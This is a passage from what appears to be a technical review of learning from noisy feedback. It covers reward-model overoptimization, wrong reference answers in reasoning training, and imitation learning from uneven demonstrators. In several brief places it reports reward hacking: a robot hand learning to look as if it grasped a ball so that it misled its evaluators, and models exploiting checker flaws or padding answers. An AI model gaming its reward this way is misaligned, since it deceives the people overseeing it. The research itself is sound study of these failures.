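Label errors are not necessary for this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced it with labels that always matched the gold model. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models that learned from its 100,000 labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. As they optimized a language model for one of the learned rewards, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. For best-of-*n*, a simple formula fitted the gold score, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for each reward model:

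$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the formula to results for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a formula with β log *d* in place of β*d* fitted better.

They explain the two constants through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One form of it, regressional Goodhart, comes from ordinary scoring error. Suppose the score is the true quality *X* plus an independent error *Z*, both averaging zero and following bell curves. The expected quality of an answer with score *s* is then

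$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary by the same amount, half of any apparent gain is real. When both have a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores about 3.5 points above average, but its true quality is only about 1.8 points above average. More optimization still helps, because this kind of error never makes true quality fall.

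The fall comes mainly from extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model keeps giving them higher scores even after extra length stops helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, and β shrank as reward models grew.

More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. This fits the earlier estimate that 45% noise left Gao, Alon and Metzler with the equivalent of 3,700 clean labels. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the best gold score for a given distance.

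Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated this design with open models and compared clean labels with a set in which 25% were flipped. They trained five reward models on the same labels, each with a different random start and order of examples, and combined the five scores in three ways:

- the average;
- the lowest score;
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, which is the variance of the five scores times a constant.

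Suppose the five models score a flawed answer at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a sound answer at 1.8. The flawed answer ranks higher by average score, 2 to 1.8, but lower by lowest score, 1 to 1.8. It also ranks lower after subtracting the variance times a constant of 0.5 from each average, because its variance of 4 reduces its score to 0, while the sound answer stays at 1.8.

Under best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 answers, none of the three ensemble methods overoptimized on clean labels. With 25% of labels flipped, averaging the scores led to overoptimization, but using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not. This is direct evidence that random flips make overoptimization harder to prevent. The ensembles also helped more on noisy data, improving the final gold score over a typical single reward model by up to about 75% with flipped labels, compared with up to about 30% with clean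 ones.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced it, but stopping it completely also took a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. By contrast, Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a stronger penalty did not help with DPO. A penalty can limit how far a system exploits a faulty reward, but it cannot recover information lost when labels were flipped.

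An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same flipped labels, and the flips increased the variance between the models, so the errors had evidently affected them differently. If all the annotators prefer confident wrong answers, all five models may learn that preference and agree with each other.

### When a small error in the reward starts to matter

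In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. They blended a true reward with a randomly generated one to make ten imperfect rewards, each further from the true reward than the last. As they optimized for the imperfect rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This figure is not an estimate for human feedback, because the imperfect rewards did not come from labels, many were far from the true reward, and the researchers counted a fall of any size.

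Their geometric explanation is more useful here. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes every policy a point in a many-sided solid. A reward is a direction in that space. An optimizer moves in that direction until it reaches a face of the solid, then moves along the face in whichever direction still increases the reward.

In two dimensions, the solid is like a fenced field. Suppose the true reward increases to the north, and the fence ahead runs east, tilted 20° to the south. A walker whose learned reward points 40° east of north gains true reward until she reaches the fence. She then follows it east and slightly south, because that still increases the learned reward, but every step lowers the true reward. If the learned reward pointed only 10° east of north, she would follow the fence the other way and the true reward would keep increasing.

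The change happens at exactly 20°, so an error of 19° does no lasting harm at this fence, but an error of 21° sends her the wrong way. As an error in a reward grows, it can therefore stay harmless over a wide range and then suddenly become harmful. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that a fall is less likely when the two rewards point in similar directions, and more likely as optimization continues and the path meets more walls.

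### Training a new agent on an old reward

A learned reward can work well for the agent it was trained with but poorly for new agents. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, an agent and its reward model train in alternation, so the comparisons mostly cover that agent's behavior. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. With a simulated running robot, longer training between rounds of comparisons made the original agent perform better but the new ones perform worse. They suggest that the comparisons had come to show mostly good running, so the reward was a poor guide for agents that could not yet run.

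In a toy task that showed this fault, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, and few comparisons came from the other. Single reward models assigned high rewards to some places in the unvisited room, and some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The simulated labels in these tests followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the failures came from gaps in the comparisons, not from a wrong model of the annotator.

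Newer work is more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons to learn a correction to an existing, imperfect reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. The existing reward may help by giving some guidance where there are no comparisons. The paper still advises training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair, because longer training can lead to behaviour the correction never covered.

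### What simulated flips leave out

Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels because human annotators often disagree about that much. But a 25% disagreement rate doesn't imply that 25% of labels are wrong. If two annotators disagree on 25% of pairs through independent slips, each is wrong only about 15% of the time. By that measure, the experiment added more noise than random human error would.

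Human errors can also depend on the content of an answer, which makes them harder to correct. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared flipping labels at random with flipping them according to the length of the answers. When length-based flips affected 20% or more of the labels, a method designed to resist noise ranked new pairs less accurately than plain DPO. Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding that the kind of noise hardly matters therefore applies to the three kinds they simulated, none of which favoured a particular style of answer.

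These experiments can't reveal the gold model's faults, because they define quality as its score. If the gold model overrates long answers, a system that learns to pad its answers will appear to improve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say the main limitation of their study is the gap between labels and what people want. They add that reward models may resemble each other, in which case a learned reward would match a gold model more closely than it would a person.

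Researchers also set the error rate of simulated flips in advance, so it stays the same whatever the system learns to do. But human evaluators can make more mistakes as a system learns to mislead them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. As the hand got better at this, its evaluators made more mistakes, and collecting more of their judgments would have rewarded the trick again.

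## Experiments with wrong reference answers in reasoning training

Researchers who flip comparison labels can't be sure how many of the original labels were already wrong. Mathematics and programming allow a cleaner test because researchers can check whether an answer is right.

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models to reason. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program called a checker compares each final answer with a reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. People write many of the reference answers, and some contain mistakes. Researchers can correct these mistakes, train one model on the original answers and another on the corrected ones, and compare the results.

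Most of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each solution relative to the other solutions to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 solutions match the reference, each of the four gets an advantage *A* of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training then makes the four more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 match or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

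A wrong reference answer can therefore mislead the model only if the model sometimes produces it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such answers active noise. Inactive noise, which the model never produces, only wastes the model's attempts, but this can still lower its performance. When Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 problems, its average score on six maths tests fell from 44.5% to 36.1% as they raised the share of inactive wrong answers from 10% to 50%.

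### Gains from wrong answers and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with increasingly poor rewards. To get wrong reference answers, they took the model's most common answer to each problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
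|---|---|
| Matching the right answer | 29.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, gained little from the flawed rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues suggested that training had brought out the Qwen model's useful habit of writing Python code, although it couldn't run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% before training to over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. At those accuracies, however, going from 65% to 90% would add only about 8 percentage points, so the habit can't explain the whole gain.

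The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to clipping, which limits how much an update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a 1% chance stops gaining at 1.2%, but a word at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

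*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Shao and colleagues found that correct reference answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

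In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) kept the right reference answers but reversed the rewards on a random 40% of problems, so wrong solutions earned 1 and right ones earned 0. Qwen-2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Training failed when rewards were reversed on 50% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise than Qwen.

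Lv and colleagues argue that a solution with a wrong final answer often contains sound reasoning that is worth rewarding. To test this, they rewarded a model for using stock phrases such as "First I need to" without checking its answers. The model's score peaked at 70.2%, then declined as its solutions grew past the length limit.

The loss from flips looks especially small because Lv and colleagues' model started at 5%. Shao and colleagues measured about 42% for the same model before training, using a different set-up. Much of the rise from 5% probably came from learning to present answers in the expected format, which doesn't require accurate rewards.

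### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the "wrong" answers used by Shao and colleagues and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases the checker had marked a right answer wrong because it was written in a different notation. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro and spot checks by hand to remove 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems whose answers were wrong.

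They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these answers. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than the same model trained on right answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for using the answer box. On MATH-500, the gap between training on right and wrong answers was 9 points, compared with 5 in the original experiment.

Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier findings of robustness are invalid. This is too strong for the coin-toss result. A coin toss uses no reference answers, so mislabelled ones can't explain the gain. The model trained on wrong answers also still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Zhu and Kang's explanation is that the wrong answers were the answers the model already gave most often, so it matched them easily and training did little to make it explore other solutions.

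They also trained on mixtures of right and wrong reference answers. Average accuracy over five tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The first 10% of wrong answers thus caused about 15% of the total drop. The 1.5-point figure is rough because two of the tests have only 30 questions each, but accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

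Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that wrong answers did less harm. They replaced right answers with the model's most frequent wrong one, and in most settings replacing up to 30% made little difference. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science, but Llama on maths and Qwen on graph puzzles got worse at 50%. The 1.5-point loss at 10% noise in the other study could also count as "little difference", so the two studies conflict mainly at high noise rates.

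Zhu and Kang's second experiment is the most relevant to human error. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in plain English with database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and together they corrected 372 examples (62%). Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The experiment compared only these two versions, so it can't show how much harm a small share of human errors would do.

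### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how an unreliable checker affects GRPO. Their central quantity is the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Right answers then have an average advantage over wrong ones of *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong and λ is the learning rate, *p* changes over time as

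$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\lambda\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of training. If the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the wrong answers gradually disappear. If it accepts wrong answers more often, they replace the right ones, and if it accepts both equally often, training favors neither. When rewards flip at random with probability η, *J* equals 1−2η, the same factor as for flipped comparisons, and is positive only when η is below one half. As long as *J* is positive, halving it roughly doubles the training steps needed, but the model should eventually reach the same accuracy.

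Rad and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. It solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

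Lowering *J* from 0 to −0.1 reduced the score by 13 points, more than lowering it from 1 to 0 did. Some of the 13-point drop may have occurred because the training software gave zero reward to answers that exceeded the length limit.

The runs were too short to show whether the noisy models would catch up. The prediction that they would catch up also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with such a penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy.

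The threshold fits Lv and colleagues' main result, since *J* is 0.2 at 40% flips and zero at 50%. It doesn't fit the gains from coin tosses, where *J* is also zero, and it fits the results with wrong reference answers poorly. A right solution never matches a wrong reference, so *J* is negative on every problem where the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Training on such problems alone should end in collapse, yet Zhu and Kang's model finished only about 10 points behind. The theory treats each problem separately, so it leaves out what a model learns on one problem and uses on another, such as sound intermediate steps. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as references, almost nothing matched and *J* was close to zero. The theory predicts no change, but the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

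Rad and colleagues also drew new errors for every solution, whereas a mistake in an answer key persists throughout training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) likewise redrew the noise each time the model saw a problem, and found little loss in performance when rewards were reversed for up to 15% of groups of solutions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) argues that such results don't carry over to persistent errors, which keep rewarding the same wrong program.

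The effect also depends on whether rewards are reversed individually or in whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing every reward in 15% of groups. This is likely because reversing every reward in a group of correct solutions leaves the rewards equal and has no effect, while reversing only one makes a correct solution look worse than the rest.

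### Whether the losses are larger than the noise

Wrong reference answers lowered accuracy by fewer percentage points than the percentage of answers that were wrong. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of answers were wrong, and 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when 62% of database examples were faulty. As a share of the improvement from training, however, the loss can be larger than the error rate. Rad and colleagues' checker with *J* at 0.7 made errors on 10 to 20% of answers, which removed 2.2 of the 8 points that training would otherwise have added, or about 28%.

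Checker errors have much larger effects when a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. Such errors can be rare at first, but training makes them common. They conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than the initial error rate, and that this explains most of the apparent contradictions between studies.

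An isolated wrong number in an answer key offers no such shortcut, because matching it earns a reward on only one problem. A mistake that annotators repeat could do more harm. For example, if annotators always forgot to remove duplicate rows when writing database queries, a model could learn to leave them in every query.

### Correcting for a known error rate

El Mansouri and colleagues adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average:

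$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Rewards can be corrected for a checker's error rates. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4, so the average reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. At these error rates, the correction raised a small Qwen model's score on grade-school maths problems from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% without noise. With real reward models whose error rates the researchers had estimated, it raised scores by up to 6.7 points.

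In the main version of their algorithm, subtracting the group's average reward cancels the FPR term, so the correction divides every advantage by *J*. This restores the strength of a signal that random errors have weakened, but it can't identify which rewards are wrong, so it also strengthens the push towards wrong reference answers.

Zhu and Kang tested five other modifications of GRPO with half of the reference answers wrong. One of them, PGFC, also corrects for noise, and they gave it the true noise rate. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on right answers. On the database queries, models trained with PGFC scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data.

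Yang and colleagues had more success by changing the reference answers during training. Their method replaces a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and its share of attempts is growing. It works because skills learned on correctly labelled problems carry over to the mislabelled ones. The method added an average of 3.6 points with inactive noise and 3.9 with active noise across noise rates from 10% to 90%.

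In the tests with active noise, however, the wrong answers came from the model's current outputs, so they could change during training, unlike a mistake in an answer key. The method would also work poorly on the wrong answers that Zhu and Kang used, because those were the model's most common answers and the method would initially have nothing better to replace them with.

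## Robot learning from demonstrators of uneven skill

When a robot copies a demonstration badly, the mistake changes what the robot faces next, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key misleads a model about only one problem. If an arm stops two centimetres short of a cup, its camera shows a scene that no demonstrator produced, because all of them reached the cup. With no example to copy, the robot is more likely to make another mistake, which can take it further from anything it has seen. Researchers call this compounding error. Because of it, a robot with a small error rate can perform badly even if every demonstration is perfect.

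### How copying errors grow

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage from copying errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the share of steps on which the copy would choose a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations the demonstrator encounters. To keep the derivation simple, we assume that she always does the same thing in the same situation.

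Until its first mistake, the copy is exactly where the demonstrator would be. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate at that step. In the worst case the copy never recovers, and pays the full cost for that step and every later one, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up over all steps gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

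With an error rate of 1%, the numbers look like this:

| Expected extra cost when ε = 0.01 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every mistake costs one step | 0.1 | 1 |
| The copy never recovers, and errs at the same rate at every step | 0.5 | 37 |
| The bound, *T*²ε | 1 | 100 |
| The most that any policy can cost | 10 | 100 |

Making the task ten times longer multiplies the expected number of spoiled steps by ten if the copy recovers from errors at once, but by about 70 if it never recovers. The bound is higher still because it allows for errors that come early. If all the errors in a ten-step task come at the first step, the chance of an error there is 10%, and each error spoils all ten steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is 1. At 100 steps, the bound equals the length of the task, so it no longer guarantees anything.

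### Correcting the copy where it goes wrong

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because a good demonstrator rarely gets into the situations where the copy needs guidance. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting examples from those situations directly. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

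1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a copy trains on the record.
2. The copy performs the task, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken.
3. A new copy trains on all the data collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

This changes the bound from *T*²ε to roughly *uT*ε, where *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over right after it. The bound comes from comparing a run that she controls throughout with runs in which the copy controls the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each extra step under the copy's control adds at most *u* times the chance of a mistake there, and there are *T* steps. If *u* is 2 and ε is 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.2 for 10 steps and 2 for 100.

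The improvement depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If the robot drops a glass, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before. The error rate ε also now covers the situations that the copy itself reaches, and it may be harder to keep at 1% across that wider range.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A person steered, and a simple linear program learned to predict the joystick position from a small image of the screen. With ordinary copying, extra laps by the person did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program almost never fell after five rounds of about one lap each, and never fell after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Programs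 trained by ordinary copying got stuck right up against obstacles, where the planner never went. In both games, ordinary copying failed because the demonstrations, though good, left out situations that the learning program got into.

### When longer tasks are no harder to copy

An average error rate of 1% over 100 steps could mean that every run contains one mistake, or that one run in a hundred is wrong from start to finish. If the copy never recovers from a mistake, the first pattern can lead to up to 100 wrong steps in every run, while the second leads to an average of one. The classic bound uses only the average error rate, so it has to allow for the first pattern.

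Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead bound the share of runs that contain any mistake at all. They analyse copies that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which is also how language models train. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the following holds with probability 1−δ:

$$\text{lost reward} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

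Here *R* is the highest total reward a run can earn, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from. The task's length, *T*, does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 95% chance that the copy loses no more than 8.5% of *R*, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *T*, and the loss can grow in proportion to *T* but no longer to *T*².

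The result assumes that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, and that their number does not grow with the length of the task. In practice, the second condition means that the copy uses one rule for all steps. Foster and colleagues found that losses did not grow with task length for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game Beamrider, but their demonstrators were neural networks and each copy had the same design as its demonstrator. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences needed a more complex policy, and the losses grew. The kart program probably did not meet the first condition, since a linear formula can hardly reproduce a person's steering exactly. That may be why correction helped there, even though Foster and colleagues prove that it has no general advantage when their conditions hold.

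### Small errors in continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the copy to choose exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time. A program can do that with chess moves or words, but a steering angle is continuous, so a copy will almost always be slightly off. How well it performs then depends on whether the small errors die out or build up.

Suppose a robot copying a demonstration drifts by one more centimetre at every step, always in the same direction, and each step also multiplies its existing deviation by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5, the deviation never exceeds 2 centimetres. If it is 1, the deviation reaches 1 metre after 100 steps. If it is 1.05, the deviation reaches about 26 metres after the same number of steps.

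Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that demonstrations may not contain the information needed to keep this factor below 1. A simplified version of their argument involves two machines. On both, any uncorrected deviation grows by 5% per step, but on one it stays on the same side and on the other it switches sides each time. The demonstrator never deviates, so her data doesn't show which machine she is using. A copy that learns the right correction for one machine will more than double the deviation at each step on the other. No correction proportional to the deviation can keep growth below 5% per step on both machines.

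The paper's main theorem covers machines that are much easier to control than unstable ones, because any disturbance dies out if the robot does nothing. Even so, for some tasks, the error of any smooth and predictable copy of the demonstrator grows at least in proportion to 1.05 to the power *T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 1.6 after 10 steps and 130 after 100. The result holds however the copy was trained, so inferring the demonstrator's goal from the same data does not avoid it. For machines that are unstable when left alone, the error can double at every step, and no kind of policy can prevent this.

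In a simulation of their main example, Simchowitz and colleagues found that learned policies strayed further from the demonstrator's behavior as training went on, even as they improved at predicting unseen demonstrations. Over longer runs, doing nothing worked better than any learned policy. The researchers also tested action chunking, in which the robot plans several actions and carries them out without new observations. This kept errors from growing exponentially because the machine settled down by itself during each chunk.

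These are worst cases, built so that the demonstrations do not show the relevant fact. The walking robot of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, but its losses did not grow with the length of the run. Losses in robot control can therefore grow exponentially, but they do not always do so.

### The learner's errors and the demonstrator's

All of these bounds compare the copy's performance with the demonstrator's, whatever her skill. A perfect copy makes her mistakes as often as she does, but the length of the task doesn't multiply the resulting loss. Her mistakes compound only if they make her harder to copy.

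Inconsistent demonstrations can keep a robot from learning a task. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, describes a small network trained to pick up a bowl. The demonstrations moved up at some points to get into position and down at nearby points to grasp. The network averaged the two and produced no coherent movement until Bedi gave it an extra input indicating the current phase of the task.

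Foster and colleagues measure the cost of inconsistency in a second bound. For a demonstrator whose actions vary at random, the main part of the loss is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

This loss shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many, not twice as many. But σ² counts only the variation that affects the reward. If a demonstrator sometimes takes the cup by the handle and sometimes by the rim, and both work equally well for her, σ² is zero and the variation does not slow learning in this way. If one grip often slips, σ² is larger. In the worst case, when every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the task's length, and DAgger cannot prevent this.

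A grip that works for a person may still fail for a robot because the robot's fingers are always slightly out of place. The bound does not account for this problem if the robot can't reproduce the demonstrator's actions exactly.

### Learning from several operators

Much of the experimental work on uneven skill builds on robomimic, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). It contains demonstrations from one skilled operator and, for several of the tasks, from a group of mixed skill. For two of the tasks, the mixed sets each contain 300 successful demonstrations from six operators at three skill levels. Bedi credits the benchmark with showing that operator skill explains a large part of the difference in performance between policies. However, comparing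 one expert with a mixed group doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because the operators in the group also differ in style.

An obvious response is curation, which means choosing the demonstrations to train on and dropping the rest. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, started from demonstrations that had all succeeded. Some nevertheless taught strategies that the robot could not carry out reliably, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses the robot's own attempts to find them:

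1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot try the task at several points during training, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict success from the position of the robot, and keep the version that best predicts attempts from the end of training.
4. Drop the demonstrations that look too much like failed attempts, and train again on the rest.

In two simulated tasks, this raised the success rate by an average of 15 to 35 percentage points over training on all the demonstrations. In one of them, where an arm fits a square nut over a peg, the average rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. It still reached 92.0% when the classifier learned from only ten attempts at each point in training. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, the gains were 15 to 40 points. With 30 trials per policy, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 15 points either way,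 so the individual gains are rough estimates, but all four tasks improved.

The method discarded demonstrations that people might well have kept. For picking up a strawberry, it tended to discard those that approached from above, and with a marker pen it discarded those that gripped the edge of the cap. Whether a demonstration is bad therefore depends partly on the robot.

These experiments suited curation because the data contained distinct strategies that a classifier could separate. In simulation, Chen and colleagues used scripted demonstrations, either alone or mixed with those of one skilled person. For the four real-world tasks, they deliberately varied the grips. They also tried a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans, using 124 crowdsourced demonstrations and 100 from experts. Success at the full task rose from 0 to 20% with curation.

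### Estimating the influence of each demonstration

A different approach is to estimate how each demonstration changes the trained policy. An influence function approximates what would happen to the policy's error on a set of trusted examples if one training example counted slightly more. Computing this exactly is too expensive for a large network. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use a simpler measure that compares gradients, the directions in which examples push the network's parameters during training. If a recorded action pushes the network in nearly the same direction as a trusted one, it gets a high score:

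$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\,\in\,\text{trusted}} \; g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

Here *g* is the gradient for action *a* in situation *s*, scaled to length 1. Because the score takes the maximum, a grasping movement only has to resemble one trusted grasping movement, not the trusted reaching movements too. The method then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the highest-scoring demonstrations whole. When Lee and colleagues selected single actions instead, they got many near-identical moments of grasping and too few of reaching.

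Policies trained on the selected data succeeded up to 23.2% more often in simulation and up to 30.0% more often on real robots than policies trained on data chosen by earlier methods. But the simulated test was fairly easy for curation, because half of the 200 demonstrations were failures, the method received ten known successes as trusted examples, and Lee and colleagues set it to keep as many demonstrations as there were successes. A record of which runs had succeeded would have solved the same problem.

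### Scores that overlook harmful demonstrations

Simpler scores look only at the movement, such as how smooth or unusual it is. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested whether such scores would find damaged demonstrations by damaging 40% of those in a simple simulated pick-and-place task. One set of damaged demonstrations had shaky movements, detours or an early end. In another, the gripper opened while carrying the object and dropped it.

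The detection figures below give the chance that a score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random damaged one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows how often the trained policy succeeded when the damage was a dropped object.

| Score used to choose demonstrations | Detects shaky or cut-off runs | Detects dropped objects | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the most similar demonstrations | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
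| Outlier score for the actions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| No selection | – | – | 36.0% |
| Clean demonstrations only | – | – | 62.7% |

The outlier score was nearly perfect at detecting the first kind of damage and close to chance on the second. Smoothness did worse than chance on dropped objects, because those demonstrations were smoother than the clean ones. Only scores that also included where the arm went could detect the drops, and using the best of them recovered less than half of the lost performance.

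Bedi's explanation for the difference, which also applies to comparisons, is that shaking averages out over many demonstrations, while a wrong action repeated at the same stage of the task does not. The shaky set still lowered performance by about 17 points, perhaps partly because it included demonstrations that ended halfway, which don't average out either. Dropped objects lowered it by about 27 points. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and the policies trained on clean data differed by nine points between the two tests, so the smaller gaps in the table may be chance. Bedi also chose the two kinds of damage knowing that one would show in the actions and the other mainly in the path of the arm.

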